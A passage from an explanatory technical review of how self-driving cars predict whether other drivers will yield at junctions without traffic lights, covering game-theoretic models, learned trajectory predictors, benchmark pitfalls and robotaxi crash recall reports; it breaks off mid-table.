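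Creeping forward can break the deadlock. The other driver sees the movement, becomes more certain that the autonomous car will go, and so has more reason to stay put. If that driver does stay put, the autonomous car can lower its estimate of *p* and go. Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the one who responds the follower. In this table the leader loses nothing and the follower loses 5 points, so moving first is an advantage as long as the other driver has noticed.

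### Predicting which outcome occurs

One way to predict who will go is to assume that drivers think only a few steps ahead. Nan Li and other researchers applied this idea, called level-*k* reasoning, to unsignalised intersections in 2018. A level-0 driver does not consider what others will do. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. If a level-0 driver simply drives on, the crossing game gives these predictions:

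| Other driver's level | What the driver expects the autonomous car to do | What the driver does | Best reply for the autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | Goes | Wait |
| 1 | Go | Waits | Go |
| 2 | Wait | Goes | Wait |

Two level-1 drivers both wait, while two level-2 drivers both go and can crash even though both are modeled as sensible. The autonomous car therefore has to estimate the other driver's level from how they approach the intersection. Level-0 and level-2 drivers both keep going and may look alike at first, but a level-2 driver has taken the autonomous car into account and is more likely to react if it creeps forward.

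The predictions depend on what a level-0 driver does. If that driver stopped for everybody instead of driving on, every entry in the third column would reverse. Lin and Tian present level-*k* reasoning as an approximation of human drivers' limited rationality, which leaves open how well any particular definition fits real drivers.

Game models are also useful for testing self-driving software, because their simulated drivers react to the car under test, which recorded traffic cannot do. Mavrogiannis and colleagues cite Tian and others, who modelled traffic at unsignalised intersections as a game to build a simulated test course for this software.

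Another approach asks how much a driver cares about other people's delays. Psychologists measure this as social value orientation, an angle *φ* that weighs a person's own reward against someone else's:

value = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other's reward

At 0° a driver is purely selfish, and at 45° both rewards count equally. Suppose a driver on the main road would lose two seconds by slowing to let the autonomous car turn, and the autonomous car would lose five if the driver didn't slow. A selfish driver doesn't slow. At 45°, slowing scores −1.4 and driving on scores −3.5, so the driver lets the car in. The driver slows at any angle from about 22° to 45°.

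In 2019 Schwarting and others built this angle into a game-theoretic model that estimates it from each driver's behaviour. Including it reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25 per cent. They also simulated merges and unprotected left turns, but they recorded human drivers on motorways, where few face head-on conflicts over who goes first, so this improvement may not carry over to intersections.

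### Moves that draw out a response

An autonomous car may learn little by watching a driver who has no reason to react. On a clear main road, an attentive driver and one looking at a phone would both hold a steady speed, so measuring that speed again would not help the autonomous car tell them apart. It can learn more by edging forward and observing the response. Suppose attentive drivers slow in 80 per cent of cases and distracted ones in only 10 per cent. Starting from even odds, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 89 per cent if the driver slows and falls to 18 per cent if not.

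In 2016, Sadigh and others built a planner that chooses such probing moves. Their car nudged towards a human driver's path, for example into the next lane, to learn about the driver's state. In simulation and in tests with volunteers, it estimated that state significantly better than a car that only observed. The volunteers used a driving simulator, where mistakes are harmless, so they may have reacted more casually than they would on a road.

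In related work the same year, Sadigh and others gave a planner a model of how people respond to the autonomous car. When its goal was to get the human driver to go first at a four-way stop, the planner had the car back up slightly. Engineers had not programmed this move; the planner produced it because the model predicted that a person would take it as an invitation to go.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues designed a planner that tries to make the order in which cars cross clear to everyone. It uses the mathematics of braids, which describes how strands pass over and under each other. Each car's position along one axis, plotted against time, forms a strand. Where two strands cross, the one on top belongs to the car that passed in front. A list of these crossings describes how all the cars got through the intersection.

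The list leaves out exact speeds and positions, so there are far fewer possibilities to consider than there are trajectories, which are unlimited in number. Three cars whose paths all conflict form three pairs, each with two possible orders, which makes at most eight combinations.

The planner estimates how likely each combination is and favours actions that make one much more likely than the others. For example, if holding a medium speed leaves a 50 per cent chance that the other car will go first and slowing early raises it to 95 per cent, this reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits. Slowing early delays the car a little, but the other driver can see what is going to happen in time to act on it.

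In simulations with two to four cars at a four-way intersection, this method led to at least 65 per cent fewer collisions than planners that reasoned about trajectories directly, and the cars took about as long to cross. The cars could observe each other perfectly and did not make U-turns. The planner also relies on the assumption that everyone is rational, which is more realistic for software than for a tired human driver.

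### Wrong models, provoked risk and exploited caution

A car that plans around its influence on other drivers relies on them responding as its model predicts. Errors in that model can make the car bolder. In the crossing game, a car that expects to be noticed may conclude after moving one metre that the other driver will yield. If 1 in 50 drivers does not see it, going carries an average penalty of 2 points from those drivers alone, and a more realistic score for a crash would make the penalty much larger.

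Probing can also create danger through the way other people react. An autonomous car creeping at 1 metre per second can stop within 20 centimetres of starting to brake, so it can easily stay out of another car's path. But suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second sees it edge out and brakes to a halt at 4 m/s², with another car following 10 metres behind at the same speed. The first car stops in 12.5 metres. If the second driver takes 1.4 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that car needs 26.5 metres to stop and has only 22.5, so it hits the first car. The autonomous car would learn that the first driver was attentive, but it would have caused a collision.

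A planner can reduce this risk by probing only when nobody is close behind the other car and by moving slowly enough that an ordinary driver has no reason to brake hard. A probe is harder to justify when the autonomous car doesn't have the right of way, because it then presses another driver to give up theirs.

The third difficulty is that drivers can learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way. In the crossing game, the best reply to a car that is certain to wait is to go. ABA Journal describes a mild version in which Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, drove a new Volvo whose cruise control kept a safe distance from the car ahead. In heavy traffic, some drivers cut into the gap. A Volvo with cruise control looks much like any other, so this shows that people use space when it is offered, not that they single out automated cars. Robotaxis are easier to recognise,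 and every car in a fleet runs similar software, so a driver who has pushed past one can expect the next to give way too.

An autonomous car could discourage other drivers from pushing in by sometimes taking its turn, but only if they believe it might not brake. With the scores above, they would do better to wait if the car took its turn in more than about one encounter in 13. If a crash lost a driver 1,000 points instead of 100, one in 125 would be enough. But no developer would build a car that keeps going into a collision to protect its reputation, and a driver who understands this can still push in. Taking a turn firmly, while staying ready to stop, probably deters drivers who are unsure but does little about the few who are determined.

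### Telling other cars instead

Cars could avoid much of this guesswork by announcing their plans by radio, as the researchers who analysed the collision between Talos and Skynet proposed. Some designs use a central controller. In Dresner and Stone's scheme, each car asks for a reservation, and the controller grants it a slot of time and space in the junction, first come, first served. Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026), in *LIDSA*, describe this scheme as one of the first to do without traffic lights.

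Lakas and colleagues replace the fixed schedule with a large language model. Cars transmit their planned manoeuvre, priority and energy preferences, and the model decides which approach goes first. Conventional software then gives each car a speed to follow. Since a language model can take seconds to answer, the system queries it when a car is 400 metres away and enforces the answer only within the last 200 metres, which leaves about 14 seconds for a reply at 50 km/h. In simulated traffic close to saturation, the system reduced average waiting time by 93 per cent compared with traffic lights on a fixed cycle.

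Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, simulated a junction where half the cars could communicate and people drove the rest. The connected cars do without a central controller and settle the order among themselves, ten times a second:

1. Each car builds its own picture of the traffic from the messages it has received, some of which may be late or missing.
2. A neural network uses up to three seconds of a human-driven car's movement to estimate whether it will keep moving, whether it will enter the junction within a second and whether its driver is aggressive.
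3. A second network chooses "stop" or "go" for the connected car, which sends the choice to the other connected cars with a time stamp.
4. Each car ranks the requests to go, mainly by waiting time and queue length, and keeps those that do not conflict with a higher-ranked one. It also changes its own "go" to "stop" if its path would conflict with a human-driven car's.

If every request has been rejected and the cars have been waiting a long time, the software reviews the rejected requests and may approve one so that the cars do not stay stuck.

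In 45 runs with 90 vehicles each, 0.10 per cent of vehicles (about four) were in a collision. The next table shows how that rate changed when Fan and colleagues altered the system or the traffic.

| Change | Vehicles in collisions before | Vehicles in collisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Connected cars stop exchanging intents | 0.10% | 1.22% |
| System stops predicting human intents, in traffic with mostly hesitant drivers | 0.09% | 0.34% |
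| 70% of human drivers are aggressive and some make abrupt moves, in heavy traffic | 0.10% | 8.42% |

Exchanging intents helped more than predicting them, but the first two rows come from different traffic, and the checks for conflicts with human-driven cars stayed on in both. The last row shows how much the results depend on the unconnected half of the traffic. The abrupt moves included sudden acceleration, emergency braking, and starting and then stopping again, and a driver made one every 12 to 22 seconds. The network predicts intent from the last few seconds, so a sudden move makes its estimate out of date. Even in calmer traffic, it recognised only 66 per cent of the aggressive drivers.

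Radio delays of up to 180 milliseconds and the loss of up to half the messages about vehicles' positions and speeds made crossings slower but hardly changed the collision rate, because each car kept the last valid message and decided again a tenth of a second later. However, the radio link was simulated, and the simulated junction had a roadside unit that observed the human-driven cars and broadcast their movements. Few real junctions without traffic lights have such a unit.

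Radio therefore adds to intent inference but cannot yet replace it, because a car still has to work out what human drivers will do for as long as they share the road. Hearing another car's plan also does not settle who should give way. By the end of training, the ranking step still overrode 20 to 25 per cent of the connected cars' own choices, so the cars also needed a common rule. In Fan's simulation they had one because they all ran the same software.

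### Three robotaxis on a street in Austin

In October 2026 three robotaxis from different companies blocked each other on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) includes a video of the scene, and *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, gives the fullest account. A Waymo met a Zoox head-on between cars parked on both sides of the street, and a Tesla Cybercab was also involved. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, moved forward and reversed again without clearing the way.

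Researchers had hoped that edging forward to claim the road and backing up to give way would settle such encounters, but each works only if the other car's software interprets it that way. A narrow street is also harder than a junction, where a car can give way by standing still. Here one of the cars had to reverse, perhaps a long way, and needed to predict that the other would follow it out without stopping again. The video cannot show why each car moved as it did. The companies' logs would be needed to distinguish a failure to infer intent from, say, a planner that found no path.

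快科技 attributes the deadlock to the companies' separate software, because their cars cannot communicate or negotiate with each other. It adds that Austin is the only city where all three run robotaxi services. Separate software probably isn't the whole explanation, since cars from a single company can also get stuck. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes three Waymos stuck on a dead-end street, where residents could not get out of their driveways.

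Better inference would not have helped in every case either. In early November, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab, according to its passenger, quoted in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). The Cybercab had nowhere to go, so inferring the other cars' intent correctly would not have freed it.

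A short rule might have resolved the October standoff, such as having the car closest to a gap between the parked cars back into it. Three competing companies would have to adopt the same rule, and their cars would have to agree on which was closest.

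## From 2018: predictors learned from recorded traffic

Most of the methods so far depend on numbers that researchers chose by judgement, such as the 0.9 in Lefèvre's network. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training software sets using recordings. The software gives the network the first part of a recorded track, compares the network's forecast with what the driver did next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these corrections, the network can forecast tracks it was not trained on.

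### Which exit a driver will take

For *A Recurrent Neural Network Solution for Predicting Driver Intention at Unsignalized Intersections* (2018), Zyner, Worrall and Nebot recorded traffic at a roundabout for two days, using the kind of lidar tracker they expected future cars to carry. Their recurrent network processes a track one measurement at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier measurements. It inferred drivers' intent 1.3 seconds before any conflict could occur. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, an autonomous car has to react about 1.0 second before the conflict point at 30 km/h and 1.4 seconds before it at 50 km/h. The forecast would therefore come early enough at typical roundabout speeds, but slightly late on a faster road.

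Their follow-up, *Naturalistic Driver Intention and Path Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), covers 23,912 vehicles at five roundabouts in Sydney. It forecasts a whole path in three steps:

1. The network receives seven measurements from about half a second of driving. Each gives the car's position relative to the roundabout entrance, its speed and its heading.
2. For each of the next 60 time steps, or 4.8 seconds, the network outputs six possible positions, each with a margin of error and a weight.
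3. A clustering program joins these positions into paths and ranks the paths by probability.

The network needs to predict several positions because the average of two good forecasts can be wrong. For example, if a driver may turn left or right, the average path leads across the central island.

During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. In a simplified version with three exits, the penalty is 0.22 if the network gave the true exit a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training therefore penalizes a confident mistake much more than an uncertain forecast.

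Each recorded track includes the rest of the driver's path, which is the correct answer for the predictor to learn. Zyner and colleagues needed labels only to balance the data and group the results. They marked every entrance and exit with a box and labelled each track left, straight, right or U-turn according to the boxes it passed through. Only 1,900 of the tracks were right turns, which go the long way round in Australia, so the software repeated the rarer turns during training.

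They kept one roundabout out of training and made one forecast for each car there as it crossed the entrance line. The table gives the distance between the forecast position and the car's true position 2.8 seconds later.

| Forecast | Average error | Worst 5% of tracks | Worst 1% of tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its speed and direction | 6.3 m | 11.2 m | 14.3 m |
| Network's most likely path | 4.0 m | 9.7 m | 13.5 m |
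| Whichever of the network's paths was closest | 3.1 m | 7.8 m | 9.8 m |

The network cut the average error by more than a third but the worst errors by only 5 per cent. In many of the bad cases, it had also predicted a better path but assigned it a lower probability.

How early the exit becomes clear depends on the car's speed. Five metres before the line, the network still predicted three possible paths for one car that went on to turn right. At the line, the car was going too fast for a left turn, so the network rated the right turn most likely, and ten metres later it was much more confident. For another car, which had stopped before entering, the forecast was uncertain in every direction. Talos also had trouble with stopped cars, but this network at least gave its forecast a low confidence.

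The network receives only one car's movements, so it can learn a driver's route but cannot represent a driver waiting for someone else.

### Larger datasets and several futures

In 2018 most public recordings came from motorways or from junctions with traffic lights. The datasets below have since become commonly used for training and testing predictors.

| Dataset | How researchers recorded it | What it covers |
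|---|---|---|
| inD | Drone | Intersections without lights in Germany |
| rounD | Drone | Roundabouts in Germany |
| INTERACTION | Drones and fixed cameras | Roundabouts, merges and intersections in several countries |
| Waymo Open Motion | Waymo's own cars | More than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each in US cities |
| Argoverse 2 | Instrumented cars | City driving, mostly in the US |
| L-GAP | Driving simulator | Left turns across an oncoming car |

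A drone has a clear view of every car, so its recordings give cleaner vehicle tracks than a car could measure from the road. Recordings made from a car include the gaps and noise that a predictor's input will have in use, but they miss whatever was hidden from that car, including vehicles that other drivers may have been reacting to.

Many newer predictors are transformers, the type of network also used in chatbots. A transformer compares each item in a scene, such as a car or a stretch of lane, with every other item and calculates how much weight to give each one. Suppose a car is about to turn, and an oncoming car scores 2 while a parked car and an empty lane each score 0. The oncoming car then gets a weight of e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 79 per cent, and the other two get 11 per cent each. The calculation works for any number of cars, so engineers don't have to decide in advance which ones matter.

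Most of these networks make multimodal predictions, meaning they predict several possible futures and give each a probability. Predicting each car separately can still cause errors when two cars meet. If each car has a 50 per cent chance of going first, multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance that both go and a 25 per cent chance that both wait. A joint predictor forecasts the cars together, so it can give nearly 50 per cent to each order of crossing and almost nothing to a crash.

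Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) used *STEP*, a software platform for comparing predictors, to test four networks trained on the same recordings of traffic at German roundabouts. A joint predictor called FJMP had larger position errors than the others but gave the best forecasts of which car would go first.

### How intent appears in learned predictors

The simplest form of intent is a class, such as left, straight or right. At irregular junctions, two exits may both be on the left, so the class doesn't identify which one the driver will take. *Open-set Intersection Intention Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the Chinese technology company Huawei, predicts a goal instead. Its network scores every exit and lane on the map by how well the car's movement matches it.

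They trained the network on simulated tracks at 77 junctions in Shanghai, then tested it on 6,346 real tracks at 98 junctions. It predicted the right exit in 95.9 per cent of cases, and in 95.1 per cent at the 47 junctions it had not trained on. A simpler network without a memory of earlier measurements was right in 93.7 per cent. These figures count the forecasts at every moment of each track, including those made when the car had nearly reached its exit. They are therefore hard to compare with Zyner's single forecast at the entrance line, and do not show how early the network was right.

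Intent can also be defined as crossing order, which is closer to yielding intent. In *Navigating Unsignalized Intersections*, Pourjafari, Ghafari and Ghaffari (2024) trained a network to predict the order in which cars pass a conflict point. Its predictions were correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent for an alternative method.

#### Learned traits

A third method is to learn what kind of driver is approaching. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) did this without labels in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*. One network compresses a driver's track into two numbers, and a second is trained to rebuild the track from those numbers alone. The second network can rebuild the track well only if the two numbers capture what distinguishes one driver's track from another's. Liu and colleagues then trained the autonomous car by trial and error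 in a simulated T-junction, using the estimated traits instead of the true ones, so it learned to cope with errors in the estimates.

Their simulated drivers make the task easier than it would be on a road. Conservative drivers aim for 2.4 metres per second, keep 0.5 to 0.7 metres from the car ahead and always yield when the autonomous car moves in front of them. Aggressive drivers aim for 3 metres per second, keep 0.3 to 0.5 metres away and never yield. In the simulation, a driver's speed and following distance therefore indicate whether they will yield. On a road, a driver who follows closely may still let somebody in, and a driver with nobody ahead has no following distance to measure.

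Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, estimate yielding directly, as a probability that another driver will yield or pass. Their model uses relative distance, speed and acceleration together with the driver's social value orientation, an angle that they calculate from how far the two cars move between readings:

*φ* = arctan(distance moved by the autonomous car / distance moved by the other car)

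If the autonomous car moves ten metres while the other car moves eight, the angle is 51°, which counts as generous. If the distances are swapped, it is 39°. The measure is easy to calculate, but a driver stuck behind a slow lorry would also look generous. The method beat existing ones in simulated lane changes on a motorway, where nobody has to cross another car's path. Wang and colleagues also cite a network that recognised yielding with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but it used data the vehicles sent each other by radio.

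Some designs remove the need to infer intent. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, 2025) describes software trained at a simulated junction where each lane allows only one manoeuvre, so a car's lane reveals its route. The software also controls every car within 30 metres of the junction, so there is no human driver whose intent to yield it must infer.

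#### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking. Engineers usually train it to imitate recorded human driving. It may learn to wait for a car that is not slowing without containing any value that represents the other driver's intent.

An end-to-end network can use the raw images, and it avoids a weakness of separate steps, where a tracker's error can remove evidence of braking before the predictor receives it. However, its mistakes are harder to diagnose. With a separate predictor, engineers can check whether the system estimated a 40 or a 90 per cent chance that the other driver would yield. A purely end-to-end model may provide no such number, so engineers cannot easily tell a wrong estimate of intent from a wrong decision. Some designs therefore train the network to output forecasts of other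 cars' behaviour as well.

### What the usual scores reward

Researchers usually compare predictors by displacement error, the distance between the forecast and the car's true position. The average displacement error is the mean over all time steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last one. Multimodal predictors give several possible forecasts, and the score normally counts only the best of six. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best forecast ends more than a set distance, often two metres, from the car's true position.

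Suppose drivers yield in 90 of 100 recordings and go first in the other ten. Suppose also that a forecast ends 0.5 metres from the car's actual position if it gets the decision right, and 15 metres away if it gets it wrong. One predictor always forecasts yielding. Another tries to distinguish the two groups. It correctly forecasts eight of the ten drivers who go first, but wrongly forecasts that 15 of the 90 who yield will go first.

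| | Always forecasts yielding | Tries to tell drivers apart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90% | 83% |
| Average final error | 1.95 m | 2.97 m |
| Miss rate | 10% | 17% |
| Drivers who go first, correctly forecast | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The first predictor scores better on every usual measure but is wrong in every dangerous case. The split was just as uneven at the Sydney test roundabout, where about 90 per cent of drivers went straight on. A program that always predicted "straight" would have been right about nine times in ten.

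Scoring only the best of six forecasts also hides poor probability estimates. A predictor that always includes both outcomes of a driver's decision gets a perfect score on that decision, even if it gives the dangerous outcome a probability of one in a thousand. A planner that weighs outcomes by probability would then pull out. Some leaderboards add (1 − *p*)² to the error, where *p* is the probability of the best forecast, but this adds at most one metre.

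Accuracy figures need the same caution. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports a model that predicted gap acceptance correctly in 83.6 per cent of cases. As with the American T-junctions, part of that accuracy may come simply from predicting the more common outcome.

### Drivers who take a short gap

Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, designed a test for the dangerous cases. They used recordings in which another driver could either cross in front of a car with priority or wait. At the last moment when the car with priority could still brake safely, each predictor had to forecast what the other driver would do.

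At German roundabouts, 33 of the drivers still undecided at that moment went first and 913 waited. A program that always predicted waiting would be right 96.5 per cent of the time but miss all 33. Schumann and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold low enough to catch every driver who goes, then scored predictors by how many waiting drivers the car could pass without braking.

For example, suppose ten drivers in 100 go first, and the lowest chance of going that the predictor gives any of them is 3 per cent. To brake for all ten, the car must brake at any forecast of 3 per cent or more. If 60 of the 90 waiting drivers also reach that level, the car brakes for them needlessly. The score is the share of waiting drivers it doesn't brake for, which is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. A predictor that gave random numbers would score about 9 per cent.

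The researchers tested six predictors, including two that forecast whole paths. They also built test sets from the least intuitive decisions, in which drivers accepted the shortest gaps or refused the longest ones. On those sets, no single predictor did much better than random numbers at both the roundabouts and the simulated left turns.

AgentFormer, a transformer with ten times as many weights as the older Trajectron++, consistently did worse, perhaps because the datasets were too small for it. Among the predictors that forecast only the decision, the simple logistic model used in gap studies often did best.

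The strict score also has a weakness, because a random fifth of 33 drivers is about seven people, and the least predictable of them sets the threshold for all the others. The result is strong evidence that these predictors were unreliable in rare cases, but it does not reliably show which of them was best.

Knowledge of how people decide may partly make up for missing data. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a model in which drivers perceive each other imprecisely, guess what the other prefers and build up evidence before acting, much as in the accumulation models. The adapted model matched or beat established learned predictors on several datasets, although it uses only the positions and speeds of two cars.

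One version of the model let both cars respond to each other, and another assumed that the car with priority kept its speed. On the least intuitive cases, the simpler, constant-speed version did significantly better in 22 per cent of comparisons and the interactive one in 7 per cent. Interaction matters in traffic, but modelling it adds parameters that are hard to fit to a few hundred decisions.

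The other remedy is much more data. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that transformers trained on 500,000 hours of driving kept improving with more computing, both at forecasting and at driving in simulation. If 3.5 per cent of undecided drivers go first, ten times as many recordings contain ten times as many of these drivers. The average error can still fall mainly because the network gets better at common cases, so rare cases need a separate score however much data is used.

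### New places and unreliable probabilities

A network trained in one country can fail in another. In the *STEP* tests, Schumann and colleagues trained networks on Argoverse 2, which was mostly recorded in American cities, and tested them on the German roundabouts. They then briefly continued the training on German data. The table gives the best-of-six average displacement error.

| Network | American data only | American data, then brief German training | German data only |
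|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.1 m | 1.8 m | 1.7 m |
| FJMP | 5.8 m | 2.6 m | 2.0 m |
| AutoBot | 5.0 m | 1.9 m | 1.6 m |
| Wayformer | 3.2 m | 1.3 m | 1.4 m |

The brief training took a twentieth as many passes through the data as training on German recordings alone, so adapting a network to a new place can take little computation, though it requires recordings from there. The Huawei network lost less than one point of accuracy at new junctions, but these were in the same part of Shanghai as the junctions it was trained on, and it predicted only the exit.

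All four networks were good at ranking drivers by how likely they were to go first. In pairs where one driver went and another waited, each network gave the driver who went the higher probability at least 96 per cent of the time. The probabilities themselves were poor, differing from real frequencies by 26 to 50 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.26 to 0.50).

A planner that weighs outcomes by their probability needs correct probabilities as well as the right ranking. In the earlier decision example, a car would go if the forecast probability of the other driver yielding was 0.999, but it should wait if drivers given that forecast yield only 90 per cent of the time. The brief training on German data reduced the calibration error only for FJMP. Wayformer's error was 0.50 however the researchers trained it, which may have more to do with how six sampled paths were turned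 into one probability than with what the network had learned.

The *STEP* tests also cast doubt on small differences between predictors on leaderboards. The researchers trained the networks nine times on different parts of the Argoverse 2 data. FJMP had looked best at joint forecasts in a single run, but over the nine runs it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than Wayformer. No network was consistently best on any score across the experiments.

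When the researchers altered recorded tracks by up to 25 centimetres to mislead the network, Wayformer's error on the roundabouts rose from 1.4 to about 10 metres. ADAPT's error rose only from 1.7 to 2.3 metres, even with changes of up to one metre. Few drivers would try to deceive a predictor this way, but the test shows how much some networks depend on fine details of a track. In the same study, networks given a measurement every tenth of a second generally did worse than those given one every quarter of a second. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning meaningless detail.

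### Recorded traffic does not react

The results in this section come from recordings or simulation, so they don't show how well a predictor would work in a car that acts on its forecasts among real drivers. Recordings contain real human decisions, but the recorded cars follow the same paths whatever the tested car does.

Suppose a recording shows a driver edging out of a side road and a car on the main road slowing to let them in. Engineers replay it with an autonomous car in that driver's place, and the autonomous car waits at the line. The recorded car slows anyway, opening a gap that would not have opened in real traffic. The opposite error happens if the autonomous car pulls out earlier than the driver did. The recorded car drives into it, and the test counts a collision that a real driver might have avoided by braking.

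Pourjafari and colleagues tested their planner on 250 scenarios from the INTERACTION recordings. It passed safely in all of them and was more cautious than the human drivers. Even with no failures in 250 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1.2 per cent. The recordings can't show whether this caution would have led other drivers to push in front, or left the car stuck as Google's was in 2009.

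Forecasts that depend on the autonomous car's own plan are especially hard to check, because a recording contains the outcome of only one manoeuvre. The 2024 predictor with 83.6 per cent accuracy can forecast the traffic separately for each manoeuvre the car might choose, and it takes less than 3.5 milliseconds to forecast 15 vehicles over ten seconds. But the researchers measured its accuracy without specifying a manoeuvre for the car.

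Reactive simulation replaces the recorded cars with models of drivers that respond to the tested car. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that Liebner's group used to recognise turns. It makes a simulated car brake for a car ahead, but on its own it does not determine whether to let a crossing car go first. Learned models can copy a wider range of behaviour from recordings. According to Brown and colleagues, a predictor forecasts how a car's current situation will develop, while a simulator generates many possible situations so that developers can find weaknesses in advance.

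Some researchers use world models, networks that generate what a car would observe next if it took a given action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests whether such models correctly predict the other traffic when the car does something different from the original run. Its 186 cases come from 72 set-ups in simulated towns, in which a car ahead brakes, a car ahead cuts in, or the conflict involves a side street. Every set-up has a version in which the tested car accelerates, and some also have versions in which it brakes or stops completely. Researchers can run the same moment in a simulator twice with different actions, which gives them a correct outcome that no road recording contains, although that outcome only shows how the simulator's own traffic behaves.

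Any reactive simulation therefore depends on a model of how people respond, which is also what the predictor is trained to learn. If the simulated drivers always brake when a car edges out, a planner that pulls out too aggressively will look safe. The recordings used to build those drivers contain few people who fail to brake, so the simulator and the predictor can both leave out this behavior, and the test would not reveal the omission.

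## From 2022: intent errors and crash records of robotaxis

Robotaxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles among real drivers, who react to them, unlike the cars in recorded data. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that involve their automated cars. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars also files a recall report with NHTSA, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update. Two of the recall reports describe crashes in which a robotaxi misjudged what another driver was about to do.

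### Cruise, San Francisco, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected left turn. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. Instead, the other driver left the lane, continued straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). Two people were injured, Shepardson (2022) reported for Reuters in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*.

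Cruise does not mention traffic lights, but the junction probably had them, because Shepardson explains an unprotected left turn as one made on a plain green light that also lets other traffic through. The light did not require the oncoming car to stop, so the robotaxi had to work out whether and when that car's path would cross its own, as it would at a junction without lights.

Cruise argues that the lane was a reasonable sign that the driver would turn, but the car's speed was evidence against it. By the formula that Liebner's group used, a driver turning on a bend with a 12-metre radius slows to about 6.5 metres per second even when cornering hard. Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes about 20 metres of braking at 7 m/s², or 46 metres at a more typical 3 m/s². A turn therefore became less likely as the car got closer without slowing.

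In an invented example, 19 in 20 drivers in such a lane turn right, so the odds of a turn are 19 to 1. Suppose a driver going straight is 50 times as likely to be doing 40 mph near the corner as one about to turn. For a car at that speed, the odds of a turn fall to 19 to 50, a probability of 28 per cent. Software that relies on the lane and gives too little weight to speed will be wrong about the drivers who ignore the lane markings.

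By the time the robotaxi braked, it may have had no move that was safe whichever route the other car took. If it kept going and the other car turned, they could collide head-on. If it stopped and the other car went straight, the robotaxi would be in its path. Cruise writes that the software had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision.

Waiting before the turn would have been safe in both cases. An oncoming car 70 metres away arrives in 6.3 seconds at 25 mph but 3.9 seconds at 40 mph. About half of the Bay Area drivers in the study by Ragland and colleagues would have accepted the longer gap, but fewer than 15 per cent would have accepted the shorter one. Cruise does not state how far away the oncoming car was when the turn began, so it is unclear whether a careful driver would have waited.

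After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and shrank the area they served. It released new software to the fleet on 6 July, then gradually allowed the turns again. The company counted one such crash in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one crash, the true rate is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. Even one in 123,560 would be too many for a large fleet, since 1,000 robotaxis each making 50 such turns a day would have a crash of this kind about every two and a half days.

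### Zoox, Las Vegas, April 2025

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox hit a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that when a vehicle edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops, the software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will continue into the lane.

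According to a Reuters report by Shepardson, the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right. The other driver stopped to yield, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting the car. The robotaxi had presumably predicted that the car would cross in front of it and steered right to pass behind.

Creeping forward is an ambiguous cue, and overconfidence about it can lead software to choose the wrong maneuver. Suppose braking in the lane has a penalty of 20 points whatever the other driver does, while steering behind the other car has none if it pulls out and 1,000 if it stops. Steering is better only if the car is more than 98 per cent likely to pull out. Software that estimates the probability at 99 per cent will steer. If only 60 per cent of drivers who creep like that pull out, steering has an average penalty of 400.

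Zoox concluded from simulation that the crash could happen only above 40 mph. Speed mattered because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *a* stops in *v*² / (2*a*) metres, so at 1.6 times the speed it needs about 2.6 times the distance. The table assumes braking at 7 m/s² and, in the last two columns, a delay of 0.4 seconds before the brakes act.

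| Speed | Braking distance | Stopping distance with the delay | Speed left after 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
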